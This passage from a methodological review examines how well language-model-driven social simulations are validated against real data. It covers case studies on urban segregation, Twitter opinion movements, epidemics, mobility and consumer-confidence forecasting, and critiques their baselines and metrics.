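The match is better tested on data that were not used to tune the simulation. Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings of their simulation of three US social movements on one week of events and tested them on a different week. For the purchasing managers' index, they tuned the settings on data from 2015 to 2018 and tested them on data from 2022 onwards. It also helps if the test period comes after the end of the language model's training data, since the model may otherwise reproduce outcomes from that data.

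How far the test is from the fitted data also matters. Hullman and colleagues distinguish between predicting the behavior of new participants in an experiment the model has already seen and predicting an entirely new experiment, which is much harder. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), Cross, Haber and Yamins show how much can go wrong when predicting a new experiment. They started with the simplest possible agent and added parts until it reproduced a known experiment, in which people trust those who pay to punish someone else's selfishness. Giving each agent a persona and prompting it to think about the other player's intentions was enough.

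Cross and colleagues then gave the same agents a different game, in which groups of four decide how much of their money to put into a common pot that the experimenter doubles and shares out equally. In one version players can also gossip about each other, and in another they can gossip and vote to exclude someone. The agents reproduced three of the six effects known from people. They contributed more when gossip was possible, as people do. But their contributions did not decline from round to round in the basic game, as people's typically do, and the threat of exclusion did not raise contributions beyond what gossip achieved. Cross and colleagues recovered the extra effect of exclusion by adding further prompts, including one about maximizing long-term earnings. Because they had adjusted the prompts to match the human result, the second experiment was no longer a test either. They also predicted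 results for conditions that nobody had yet tried on people. Such a model could be most useful there, but there are no human data yet to check its predictions against.

### The right end by the wrong course

Averaging contributions over all rounds would have hidden the simulation's failure to reproduce their decline. Lee and Seering (2026), in *SLALOM*, call this general problem the "stopped clock" problem, after the clock that is right twice a day. For example, a simulated public may end up complying with a policy, as the real one did, but out of apathy rather than persuasion.

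One response is to compare the whole course of the simulation with the real data. Zhang and colleagues score this match separately, using measures that change when the same values occur in a different order. This rules out the final value and the average over the run. A period-by-period comparison meets this requirement but can be too strict about timing. Suppose that weekly cases in a real outbreak run 1, 2, 5, 2, 1 and the simulation gives 1, 1, 2, 5, 2, the same wave a week late. The absolute weekly gaps add up to 8, a large error even though the simulation reproduced the wave.

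Lee and Seering use dynamic time warping, which lets one series stretch or pause to line up with the other, provided that neither runs backwards. If C(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i simulated values with the first j real ones, then

C(i, j) = |s_i − y_j| + the smallest of C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1) and C(i−1, j−1)

In the example, the first two simulated weeks both match the first real week, the next three match in order, and only the last real week has a gap, of 1. The total gap falls from 8 to 1. This way of matching is sensible for judging whether an outbreak rises and falls realistically, but it would be a poor choice for a hospital that needs to know which week patients will arrive.

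Lee and Seering combine this score with gates, which are ranges that the simulation must fall within at set points in its run. They derived the gates from recordings of 15 groups of four people designing a product, setting each at the human average plus or minus two standard deviations. A quarter of the way through, a few people typically did most of the talking. By the 70% mark, the talk was more evenly shared and people's wording had become more alike. Lee and Seering tried the method on three hypothetical simulations, where a lower score is better. One that moved through the same phases as the human groups scored 0.049, one in which little changed scored 0.096, and one in which a single speaker took over scored 0.480. The score can tell such cases apart, but they invented all three, and no language-model simulation has yet been tested against the gates. The method also needs detailed data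 over time, which social scientists seldom have.

Another response is to check the individual decisions, because errors can cancel out to give a correct total, and different motives can lead to much the same pattern, as Schelling's checkerboard model showed. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, give the example of a simulated social network that splits into camps of like-minded users in every run, but through an unstable process, with many of the agents ending up in a different camp each time. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) raises a similar objection to aggregate statistics and compares the simulated users' behavior with that of the real users.

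Checks on individual agents also need baselines. Zhang and colleagues report that, for the influential users in their simulation of the MeToo movement, the language model took the same stance as the real person in 96.8% of cases. But the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cases of a stance that were right with the share of real cases the model found, was only 0.34. If almost everyone in the data supported the movement, as seems likely, a program that always answered "support" would get about the same accuracy and, averaged over the three possible stances, an F1 score of about 0.33. The high accuracy may therefore be very weak evidence that the model can recognize a dissenter.

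### What studies compare in practice

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 papers that simulated human social behaviour with interacting language-model agents. They found the papers mainly through a database search in March 2025, and recorded the main method or methods each one used to support its claim to realism.

| Method | Main | Secondary |
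|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 |
| Judgement by experts, crowdworkers or a language model | 12 | 2 |
| Comparison with human data | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with an earlier model | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

Of the papers Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, 34% used human data as a main test, 34% relied on someone's judgement of whether the output seemed right, and 40% relied on a resemblance to known patterns. By their count, subjective evidence was the only evidence in 15 papers and the main evidence in 22 (63%). In some papers, a language model judged the output of another language model, or its own.

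The picture is worse than the table suggests. Most papers reported a single run, so a reader can't tell a typical result from a lucky one. Cost is part of the reason. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation of 100 agents would cost $5 per run with one of the cheapest language models of June 2025, and $5,000 for the 1,000 runs needed to vary two settings properly. Papers also often tested something other than what they set out to explain. For example, realistically written posts do little to support a simulation of how a platform's algorithm changes behaviour, which should instead match real data on who shares what with whom. When papers did compare texts statistically, the simulated ones were longer, more polite and more articulate than the real ones, differences that human judges often miss.

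The review is small, and one person did all the coding. It reports signs of progress, because roughly half of the papers included some objective comparison with something outside the model. It also argues that validation is harder with language models than with rule-based agents.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (September 2026 version) covers a much larger sample of 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. One of its six criteria is whether a study that claims to resemble human society uses real human data as its reference, and not just a theoretical model. Among the studies that reported enough to tell, 36.1% did. This is close to the third that Larooij and Törnberg found. The two definitions differ, but the comparison gives no sign that practice has improved much.

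The average hides large differences between subjects. Real data served as the reference in 69% of studies of how information and misinformation spread, where social-media records are plentiful, and in 58% of studies of polarization. The share was 39% for markets and prices, 38% for opinion dynamics and 18% for conformity. None of the ten studies of open-ended agent societies, which follow directly from Smallville, used real data as the reference. According to the audit, scoring a simulation only against a theoretical model compares one model with another, and the audit's percentages are upper limits because many papers leave out the details needed to check them. The percentages also count any study that used real data as its reference, however poor the match.

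## Do the simulations reproduce segregation, shifts in public opinion and epidemics?

Well-known rule-based models of segregation, public opinion and epidemics existed long before language models, so researchers can compare a language model's decisions with those rules as well as with real records. A simulation that matches the rules well may still match the records poorly.

### Ten classic models

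The ten models that Zhang and colleagues re-ran with language models simulate traffic on a road, a flock of birds, a crowd leaving a building, foragers gathering sugar, a game in which players want to be in the minority, a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Schelling's segregation, civil unrest, the spread of a rumour, and Hegselmann and Krause's opinion dynamics. They have between 40 and 810 agents and run for 30 to 200 steps. In each one, the language model receives the same information as the rule and chooses from the same actions. The score of a run is

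score = 1 − √(the average of ((x_k − r_k) / r_k)² over all measures k)

where x_k is the run's result on measure k and r_k is the average of ten runs of the original rules. A run that is exactly right on one of two measures and 20% off on the other scores 1 − √(0.04/2), or 0.86. Averaged over the ten models, runs of the rules themselves score 0.911, DeepSeek-V3 scores 0.900, GPT-4o 0.898 and Qwen3-235B 0.885.

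The gap between the rules and the language models is widest in the prisoner's dilemma tournament. The strategies there are fixed, so the rules give almost the same result every time, and any mistake by a language model counts fully against it. The opinion model gets the lowest scores, even when the rules run it, because it is scored on the number of separate opinion groups left at the end. That number is small, so one extra group where the reference has three is an error of a third. The flock is also difficult because each bird must choose an exact heading. Language models thus do worst on decisions that require precise calculation, and few decisions in a simulated town are of that kind.

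The average score also depends on what is measured in each model. Schelling's model gets one of the highest and steadiest scores, but its two measures are the number of contented residents at the start and at the end. The starting number depends mainly on the random layout. The final number is close to the whole population in any run that settles, and Schelling's own boards settled with both mild and extreme separation. A high score therefore gives almost no information about how segregated the board became. The rumour model has a similar weakness because one of its two measures is the size of the network, which is fixed before the rumour starts to spread.

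Zhang and colleagues got more informative results from a separate run of Schelling's model with a threshold of 3/8. When the language model was given only the rule's numbers, it followed the same course as the rule, and every agent was content by step 12. When it was given a verbal description of the neighbourhood and a persona with moving costs and patience, agents moved less readily, and the board reached the same fully segregated end at step 18. The slower course is plausible because real households hesitate before moving, but the study did not compare it with records of real moves. Reproducing the rule's results shows only that the language model matches Schelling's assumption about how people behave.

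### Rebuilding Chicago

Zhang and colleagues compare their Chicago simulation with the real city. They place 19,235 agents, sorted into 241 archetypes, in 781 tracts according to the 2010 census. They then move 15% of households to random places, which makes the city less segregated, and have DeepSeek-V3 decide for 15 steps whether households stay or move. This tests whether the decisions rebuild the 2010 pattern.

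Besides the dissimilarity index, the table below includes Black isolation, which is the Black share of the population in the average Black resident's tract, and Black–White exposure, which is the White share in that tract. The last column is the percentage of the initial gap to the census value that the simulation closed. For Black–White dissimilarity, it is (0.782 − 0.716) / (0.835 − 0.716), or 55%.

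| Measure | After the displacement | After 15 steps | 2010 census | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black–White dissimilarity | 0.716 | 0.782 | 0.835 | 55% |
| Hispanic–White dissimilarity | 0.500 | 0.577 | 0.608 | 71% |
| Asian–White dissimilarity | 0.423 | 0.435 | 0.434 | All of it |
| Black isolation | 0.658 | 0.700 | 0.797 | 30% |
| Black–White exposure | 0.135 | 0.104 | 0.081 | 57% |

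Every measure moved in the right direction, and five runs with different random displacements gave nearly the same results. The perfect score for Asian–White dissimilarity means little, because the initial gap was only 0.011 and the starting value was uncertain by 0.006. The weakest result is for Black isolation, where less than a third of the gap closed.

The simulated households probably brought the overall level of segregation closer to the census while making the map of who lives where less accurate. After 15 steps, the R² between the simulated and real racial shares of the tracts was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was probably higher before any household had made a choice. If the displaced households scatter evenly, each tract's racial share becomes 85% of its census value plus 15% of the city average. Every tract's distance from the city average then shrinks by 15%, which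 gives an R² of 1 − 0.15², or about 0.98. This is a rough estimate, and chance in where households landed would lower it a little, but the same assumption predicts a starting Black–White dissimilarity of 0.85 × 0.835 = 0.71, very close to the reported 0.716.

### Five rules for the same city

Zhang and colleagues also ran five rule-based versions, with ten random displacements each. The first sends households to random tracts. The second is Schelling's rule with a threshold of one half, in which a discontented household moves to a random neighbouring tract with room. The third keeps that threshold, but the household picks the neighbouring tract with the highest share of its own group. The fourth gives each archetype its own threshold from published research. The fifth scores each tract by a weighted sum of racial fit, safety, schools, transport, amenities and housing cost.

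| Decision procedure | Black–White dissimilarity after 15 steps |
|---|---|
| Random tracts | About 0.05 |
| One threshold, random neighbouring tract | 0.743 |
| One threshold, best neighbouring tract | 0.788 |
| A threshold for each archetype | 0.875 |
| Weighted sum | 0.839 |
| Language model | 0.782 |
| 2010 census | 0.835 |

On this measure, the language model does slightly worse than a rule with a single made-up number and much worse than the weighted sum, which almost matches the census value. Zhang and colleagues base their case for the language model on the other groups. Both the weighted sum and the archetype thresholds push Asian–White segregation well past its real level, while the language model closes much of the two wide gaps and leaves the narrow one unchanged. Movement also slows under the language model, from about 1,050 agents in the first step to about 250 in the last,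 whereas under every rule as many households as the program allowed were still moving at the end.

This difference is real and would matter to anyone simulating a policy over many years. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the language model, for three reasons.

The simulation starts with 85% of households where the 2010 census found them, so it never has to produce a segregated city from a mixed one. The same census also provides the target, so no data are held out. A harder test would start from an earlier census and try to reproduce a later one.

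The second reason is that the modellers control how far households can sort themselves. Besides limiting moves and arrivals, the program sets a separate move budget for each racial group and caps the own-group share of the tracts a household may choose. Zhang and colleagues added these controls to prevent runaway sorting. When they removed the constraints on a connected area of 218 tracts, segregation rose above the census level, and they conclude that the constraints set the stopping point. The rules ran under the same move budget, capacity limits and caps on arrivals, so those limits can't explain why two of the rules overshoot and the language model doesn't. But the own-group cap isn't on the list of shared limits, and if it applied only to the language model's choices, it would account for part of the gap.

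The third reason is that the prompt already specifies much of the behaviour. It gives each archetype a mobility rate, an ideal percentage of its own group, and weights for seven considerations such as schools and safety, all drawn from nine published studies. One simulated White family explains its decision by "demographic familiarity (White residents below preferred threshold)", a threshold the modellers supplied. Zhang and colleagues write that differences between the groups' preferences arise with no hand-coded preference rule. This is true of the code, but the numbers behind those differences were in the prompt.

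One of the study's experiments removed race from the prompt. In the 218-tract area, Black–White dissimilarity then fell by 0.033 over the run, while in a matched run with the full prompt it rose by 0.110. Shuffling schools, safety and the other non-racial attributes among the tracts kept about 60% of the recovery in segregation. So racial information determines whether segregation rises or falls, and the other attributes affect how fast it changes. But agents following a rule that ignored race would not rebuild racial segregation either, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model is needed.

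The language model's remaining role is to weigh the seven considerations and, above all, to keep agents in place when a move would bring only a small gain. Adding a moving penalty to the weighted sum would test whether that restraint requires a language model. Removing the preference figures from the model's prompt would test how much the model has learned in training about where people want to live.

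### Three movements on Twitter

*Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) is the best-known test of simulated public opinion against real data. It used a hybrid simulation with 300 influential users and 700 ordinary ones. The model was a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, although Zhang and colleagues rely on them as evidence for the hybrid method.

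Mou and colleagues collected tweets about MeToo, the end of the *Roe v. Wade* abortion ruling and Black Lives Matter. For each movement, they chose 1,000 people who had taken part. A language model drives 300 of them, made up of the 100 most retweeted users and 200 active users from their networks. A program scored everyone's real tweets from −1, strongly against the movement, to 1, strongly for it, and the simulation has to match the average of these scores over time. That average reflects what active Twitter users posted, which may be far from what the public thought.

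Each movement has two periods of about a week. In the *Roe* case, the first week follows the leak of the Supreme Court's draft and the second follows the ruling. The researchers tuned the rules for ordinary users on the first week, without any language model, so the second week is held out, at least for the rules' settings. They tried five rules, including Hegselmann and Krause's, each with and without the 300 language-model users.

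| Correlation with the real series | MeToo | *Roe v. Wade* | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best version with rules only | 0.483 | 0.733 | 0.448 |
| Best hybrid version | 0.724 | 0.758 | 0.605 |
| Difference | 0.241 | 0.025 | 0.157 |

The hybrid had a higher correlation than the rule alone in all fifteen pairings of a rule with a movement. It helped most where the rule alone went wrong. In the *Roe* simulation, one rule moved opinion in the wrong direction, with a correlation of −0.776, and adding the language-model users raised the correlation to 0.361. Where the rule was already good, as in the best *Roe* version, the gain was tiny.

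Fifteen out of fifteen is a consistent result, but the individual numbers are uncertain. Each series has only 14 points, 12 hours apart. Even if those points were independent, which opinions on successive days are not, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.605 would run from about 0.11 to 0.86. The best versions were also chosen from five by their results on the test week itself, which makes both rows of the table look better than a forecaster would have managed in advance.

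In eight of the fifteen pairings, the hybrid's average attitude was further from the real average than the average from the rule alone. With the rule that gave the best correlation for Black Lives Matter, the error rose from 0.004 to 0.038 on the scale from −1 to 1. These errors are small but systematic. According to Mou and colleagues, the language model tends to write posts with a clear stance, and the more users it portrays as supporters, the more the average overstates support.

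The hybrid also had information that the rules lacked. Its 300 users read descriptions of real events as they happened, such as a report of arrests at protests at step 11 of the *Roe* simulation, while the rules only averaged other people's opinions. Some of the improvement may come from this news, and a fair comparison would nudge the rule-driven users at the same steps. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to label the stance of the real tweets, so if it tends to misread ambiguous tweets as supportive, that tendency could affect both the simulated posts and the real data they are scored against.

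### Accurate about supporters, poor on everyone else

Mou and colleagues also checked the 300 simulated users one at a time, giving each the real context and comparing its post with what the person had written. As with MeToo, accuracy on stance was high but the F1 score was low for the other two movements.

For comparison, the last row of the table gives the F1 of a program that labels everyone a supporter and is as accurate as the language model. If its accuracy is a, its F1 is 2a/(1 + a) for supporters and 0 for neutral users and opponents. The reported score is the average of the three.

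| | MeToo | *Roe v. Wade* | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.968 | 0.943 | 0.899 |
| F1 of the language model | 0.340 | 0.336 | 0.374 |
| F1 of "everyone supports it" | 0.328 | 0.324 | 0.316 |

The language model does barely better than always giving the same answer, except perhaps for Black Lives Matter. Mou and colleagues explain that it rarely produced posts that weren't supportive, whereas real users often share a link or mention someone without making their stance clear. A simulation like this could follow a movement whose supporters write most of the posts, but it would be poor at predicting a backlash.

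The researchers also tested ways of breaking up echo chambers in the MeToo simulation. Simulated posts were more toxic on average when users were shown opposing opinions (a score of 0.143) than when they were given a public space for discussion (0.116). No real-world data series exists for either change, so these results are untested predictions.

### Writing what users write

A more recent paper, *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2026), tests the posts themselves. It uses political posts on X, formerly Twitter, from the first half of 2023, written by members of the national parliaments of the United States and Germany, along with ordinary users' replies. A small language model, Llama-3.2 with 3 billion parameters, was prompted to write what a given person would write. It received a name, a party and a topic for each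 politician, and examples of earlier replies for each person replying.

They tested the model on posts that were not in the training data, first with these instructions alone and then after fine-tuning (further training on real posts). A classifier rated the tone of each real and simulated text. For English replies, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.39 with instructions alone and 0.59 after fine-tuning. Simulated replies were about a third longer than real ones with instructions alone, and slightly shorter than real ones after fine-tuning.

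The German results were far worse. With instructions alone, the correlation for the tone of replies was 0.07, and the replies were nearly twice as long as the real ones. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.25, but it varied so much between samples that it is hard to distinguish from zero. The German collection started with 185,000 replies and the English one with 17.8 million, so a lack of training examples may explain part of the difference.

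Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure realism in the setting where they fitted the agents and report it alongside any simulation findings. A larger model might do better from instructions alone, and their data cover only the most active users. Still, the study shows that agents that are realistic in English may not be realistic in other languages. This also matters for the hybrid simulations, where the tone of each influential user's message directly affects everyone else's opinions.

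### Epidemics with no real outbreak

In 2023, Williams and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to drive a simulated epidemic in Dewberry Hollow. They did not match it to real epidemic data, so there were no data to hold out for testing. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (Williams and Hosseinichimeh, 2026) describes the standard set-up, in which two of 100 agents start infected. Anyone who goes out meets five others, each contact with an infected agent passes on the virus with a probability of 10%, and an infection lasts six days. If nobody changed their behaviour, the first cases would each infect about 5 × 0.1 × 6 = 3 people. Any later flattening of the curve comes from the agents' decisions to stay at home.

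Those decisions are regular enough that *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* describes them with a short equation fitted to 462 answers from a DeepSeek model. An agent is more likely to stay at home if it has symptoms, and also as the share of newly infected people in town rises, though the effect of that share levels off. When this equation replaced the language model, an ordinary epidemic model reproduced the longer outbreak and repeated waves of the original simulation, and its peak was one-seventh as high as when agents did not react to the epidemic. To reproduce the aggregate pattern, a modeller could therefore ask the language model a few hundred questions and use a formula for the rest.

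The shape of the response therefore matters most, and the invented town gives no evidence that real people respond this way. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024), a review, calls this perhaps the most important open question about such models.

In *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models*, Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026) tested whether language models reproduce known epidemiological relationships among people who inject drugs, a group in which hepatitis C spreads through shared syringes. They gave three newer models 224 personas, each once with stable housing and once homeless, and asked about the person's behaviour, such as how often they inject and whether they share syringes. They then checked the answers against 28 relationships whose direction is known from earlier research, for example that homeless people are more likely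 to inject in public.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced the direction of 64% of the relationships, GPT-OSS-120B 68% and DeepSeek-V3.2 46%. Random guessing would get about half right. Some failures occurred because a model gave every persona the same answer, which leaves no relationship to measure. When Mao and colleagues asked the models directly which way each relationship goes, they answered correctly 82% to 93% of the time, but the behaviour they generated often contradicted those answers. For instance, all three models correctly answered that people who inject more often smoke or snort drugs less, but in Claude's simulated population the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.85. An epidemic model built on this simulated behaviour could produce a reasonable total of infections and still mislead a health department about whom to help.

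### New York City and a forecast of infections

Chopra and colleagues compared their simulated New York with real data in two ways, the first of which concerned work. GPT-3.5 decided whether each of the archetypes would go to work between December 2020 and March 2021, and the researchers compared the changes in each borough with the official labour-force participation rate. The correlation rose as they added information about the disease and then about stimulus payments to the prompt. With the fullest prompt, it was positive in three of the five boroughs. This is weak evidence, because the official rate is monthly and so gives about four figures for each borough. The researchers also tried all three prompts on the same data, so the last one has not been tested on separate data.

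The second comparison is stronger because it tests forecasts against data that were not used to fit the simulation. Chopra and colleagues fitted the simulation's parameters to real infections and unemployment between December 2020 and April 2021, then used it to forecast the next 16 weeks of infections and 80 weeks of unemployment. The table gives the mean squared error of each design.

| Agents | Unemployment | Infections |
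|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million, archetypes with GPT-3.5 | 24.59 | 95.17 |
| 8.4 million, written rules | 41.05 | 2,914.73 |
| 300, one GPT-3.5 call each | 56.98 | 4,311.70 |

For infections, the archetypes' squared error is about thirty times smaller than the rules', but squaring exaggerates the difference. The square roots are about 9.8 and 54, a ratio of 5.5. For unemployment, they are 5.0 and 6.4. If these are percentage points, even the best version misses by about five points, which is a lot for an unemployment rate.

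The rule-based version was also a weak baseline. Its agents follow the infection formula without the term for staying at home, so nobody isolates when cases rise. The results show that a simulation in which people react to an epidemic can forecast it better than one in which they don't. Whether GPT-3.5 models that reaction better than a simple rule would, such as "more people stay at home as cases go up", remains untested. The simulation was not fitted to data from the forecast period, but GPT-3.5's training data may have covered it, and Chopra and colleagues list this possible contamination among their limitations.

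They then used the fitted simulation to ask why the Omicron wave was so much larger than the Delta wave. When they told the agents that the pandemic had been going on for 30 weeks longer, fewer of them isolated and the simulated Delta wave grew. They concluded that fatigue, along with Omicron's greater infectiousness, made the Omicron wave larger. Fatigue may have contributed, but Omicron could also infect many people who were immune to earlier variants, and changing one sentence of the prompt can't separate the two explanations.

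### A forecast of where people go

The simulation by Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, tries to match behaviour directly. Its real series are Google's daily figures for the United Arab Emirates, which show how much more or less time people spent in six kinds of place than before the pandemic. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite received a persona, the date and an index of how strict the government's measures were, and gave a probability for each kind of activity. The researchers averaged the answers of ten personas and converted them to Google's scale with a straight line:

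predicted change in category k = α_k × (average probability for k) + β_k

They chose the two numbers for each category using data from April 2020 to March 2021, and tested the result on held-out data from October 2021 onwards. They compared it with gradient boosting, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. The table gives the root mean square error in percentage points.

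| Kind of place | Gradient boosting | Language-model simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and recreation | 23.17 | 14.42 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.31 | 45.67 |
| Parks | 28.05 | 18.91 |
| Transport stations | 38.72 | 52.55 |
| Workplaces | 70.45 | 7.55 |
| Homes | 6.13 | 15.41 |
| Average of all six | 32.47 | 25.75 |
| Average without workplaces | 24.88 | 29.39 |

Koaik and colleagues report that their simulation improves on gradient boosting by 20.7% on average, but the gain comes entirely from workplaces. Excluding workplaces, the simulation's error is 18% larger than that of gradient boosting. Gradient boosting's error of 70 points on workplaces suggests that something went wrong with it there, so beating it is weak evidence for the simulation. The researchers also name a second baseline, repeating the previous day's figure, but report no comparison with it.

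The paper suggests that a language model helps predict activities people decide on in response to policy, such as going to the office, but not routines such as buying food. The workplace and park results fit this idea, but three categories on each side are little evidence for a theory. The test covered ten dates and ten personas. A version with a single persona had an average error of 32.15, about the same as gradient boosting.

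*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) extends the prediction to hospital admissions during the pandemic in France. Language models estimate how much people in different groups meet one another under the conditions of the time, and an epidemic model uses these estimates to predict admissions over time. Nobody had measured real contacts over the same period, so the researchers checked the estimates against contacts reconstructed from mobility data, and the predicted admissions against real hospital figures. Different language models gave different contact patterns. The test covers a past period that the models may have seen described in their training data, and the researchers write that only a new epidemic could show whether the method works beyond that period.

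Agents can also be based on what people say they would do. *The Epi-LLM Framework* (2026) uses survey answers to set up each agent, simulates a disease spreading through the agents' contacts, and compares the agents' behaviour with that of the people surveyed. Survey answers are easier to collect than records of contacts, but people don't always do in an outbreak what they said they would.

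## Do the simulations reproduce economic indicators and market behaviour?

Statistical agencies publish figures on jobs, prices and confidence every month, so a simulated economy can be tested more strictly than a simulated epidemic. Its results can be checked against many figures, including some published after the language model's training data ends. The first simulations of a whole economy did not take advantage of this.

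### Two curves from EconAgent

Each month in EconAgent, the language model sets each agent's propensity to work (the probability that it works) and propensity to consume (the share of its money that it spends). Ordinary code then calculates the economy's output, wages, prices and savings.

The evidence for EconAgent was that its aggregate results followed two textbook regularities. Under the Phillips curve, inflation tends to be higher when unemployment is lower. Under Okun's law, unemployment falls when output grows quickly. Reproducing both was a notable result in 2023, but it is weak evidence that the agents behave like people.

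The Phillips curve and Okun's law are stylized facts, which set only the direction of a relationship. An economy with 20% unemployment and 30% inflation can still have a good Phillips curve. The surrounding code can also produce such a regularity by itself. If only working agents produce goods, output falls whenever fewer of them work, whatever the reason, so something like Okun's law follows almost from arithmetic. Matching a real monthly series is much harder, because the simulation has to get the size and timing of every movement right.

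Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?*, examined the individual decisions behind the aggregate results. They used the Survey of Consumer Expectations, in which about 1,100 US household heads answer questions on spending and jobs every four months. For each respondent, a language model received the person's characteristics, recent data on unemployment, prices and interest rates, and the model's own previous answer. It then predicted how the household's spending would change over the next 12 months.

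The researchers compared the models' average answers with the real ones over 24 waves from 2016 to 2023, using a rank correlation. GPT-5 reached 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.65, GPT-3.5 0.36 and Claude 3.5 Haiku −0.12. The agreement disappeared when they compared real and simulated groups split by age, education, home ownership or income. Of the 16 average correlations, 12 were negative, and the highest was 0.19. Small groups give noisy averages, which accounts for some of the drop. Still, a model that tracks the national average but not the averages for renters or pensioners is a poor guide to who will cut spending after a rate rise. GPT-5's training data also cover the whole period, so its 0.84 may be partly recall.

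Liu and colleagues tried to correct the decisions by giving the language model a chain of causes to follow, for example from higher interest rates to more expensive borrowing to lower spending, with a stronger effect on poorer households. A language model proposed the links and checked them against published abstracts. With these chains, the answers matched the survey better, and EconAgent came closer to historical economic trends. However, the modeller is then supplying part of the behaviour that the language model was supposed to provide, as with the preference figures in the Chicago simulation.

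### Consumer confidence from simulated households

ConsumerSim, a simulation of consumer confidence, is the most ambitious comparison with a real series. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, and it is also one of the trial cases for SocioVerse2. The paper's first version, from June 2026, differs so much from a later revision that the two are best treated as separate studies.

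In the first version, the US target is the University of Michigan's index, which is based on five survey questions, such as whether the household is better off than a year ago and whether now is a good time to buy large items. The simulation starts from a fixed core of 5,000 households drawn from a large census survey. Each month, GPT-4o receives a household's persona and a selection of economic data and news from before the survey date. Mortgage rates weigh more for homeowners, and share prices weigh more for shareholders. For each question, GPT-4o returns the probabilities of a positive, neutral and negative answer.

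The program then extends these answers to 250,000 households. It sorts the population into cells by age, income, race and type of area, and estimates the share giving each answer in a cell as

share = (τ × baseline share + sum of the core households' probabilities) / (τ + number of core households)

Suppose the baseline share of positive answers in a cell is 30%, τ is 10, and the cell has 20 core households whose probabilities of a positive answer add up to 12. The estimate is (0.3 × 10 + 12)/(10 + 20), or 50%. A larger τ would keep the estimate closer to the baseline. The added households draw their answers from these estimated shares, and the program weights the cells by their size in the population.

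The result is still not the forecast. The last step is the blending with the previous official value:

forecast = λ × last month's official value + (1 − λ) × simulated value

The weight λ therefore applies to the official value, and the simulation gets 1 − λ. λ is 0.4 for the United States, 0.6 for the European Union and 0.7 for Japan. If last month's official index was 60 and the simulated households give an index of 50, the forecast is 54 with the US weight and 57 with the Japanese one. In the EU and Japan, last month's official figure has more weight in the forecast than the simulation does.

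Lin and colleagues chose the weights using data from the first six months of 2024, trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table gives the root mean square error for those same months. Each index has its own scale, so errors are comparable only within a row.

| | Simulation alone | Last month's value alone | Chosen blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.18 | 4.52 | 3.18 |
| European Union | 2.61 | 2.69 | 1.97 |
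| Japan | 1.86 | 1.91 | 1.55 |

On its own, the simulation beats last month's value by 3% to 8%. Blending the two does far better than either, which suggests that the households add some information, although averaging any two equally accurate forecasts with unrelated errors cuts the error by about 29%, close to the reduction in the US. The weights were also chosen on these same months, which favours the blend.

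### Was "same as last month" among the competitors?

The main test of the first version covers the 75 months from January 2020 to March 2026. For the US, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.959 with the official index and a mean absolute error of 3.45 points. For the EU, the figures are 0.882 and 1.61, and for Japan, 0.824 and 1.36. In all three regions, the simulation outperforms twelve statistical methods on every reported measure.

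A correlation of 0.959 is less impressive than it sounds, because the index moves slowly and any method that tracks it with a short lag will correlate with it. In the later revision, repeating the previous month's value gave a correlation of 0.919 over 20 eventful months.

Lin and colleagues name that simple method as a comparison when describing their evaluation, but it is not among the twelve they list, which are three-month averages, autoregressions, exponential smoothing and regressions on economic data and news. In the first version, "same as last month" appears only as the λ = 1 end of the grid above.

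The official figures can fill in the missing row for one window. Lin and colleagues report a separate US check covering April to June 2026, after the knowledge cutoff they give for the language model. The index was 57.6 in March, 56.4 in April, 53.2 in May and 49.5 in June.

| April to June 2026 | Mean absolute error | Root mean square error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last month | 2.70 | 2.91 | 0.977 |
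| Simulation | 2.74 | 3.10 | 0.971 |
| Strongest of the reported baselines | 3.53 | 3.98 | 0.914 |

The simulation outperforms the reported baselines but does slightly worse than the omitted one, though three months is too short a period to settle much. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a different set of monthly predictions from the project's public page. For these months, those predictions are closer to the actual values, with an average error of 1.49. Neither paper explains why the two sets differ.

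The same public list allows a check on the last seven months of the main test, September 2025 to March 2026:

| Mean absolute error | Simulation | Same as last month |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.32 | 1.73 |
| European Union | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Japan | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The simulation predicted Europe well over this short period, but it was too optimistic about the US in all seven months. Its predictions for Japan barely count as predictions, since each is within 0.3 points of the previous month's official value and six of the seven are within 0.1.

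The model's knowledge cutoff is unclear. The first version names GPT-4o as the model and March 2026 as its cutoff, without explanation. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the model as first released can't have learned anything from 2026. Either the researchers used something other than the original GPT-4o, or the date is wrong. The check on April to June 2026 is still valid, because those months fall after the cutoff in either case. But if the true cutoff was in 2023, more than two years of the main test also fell after it, and the researchers could have reported results for a much longer period than three months that the model couldn't have learned about.

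### What carries the forecast

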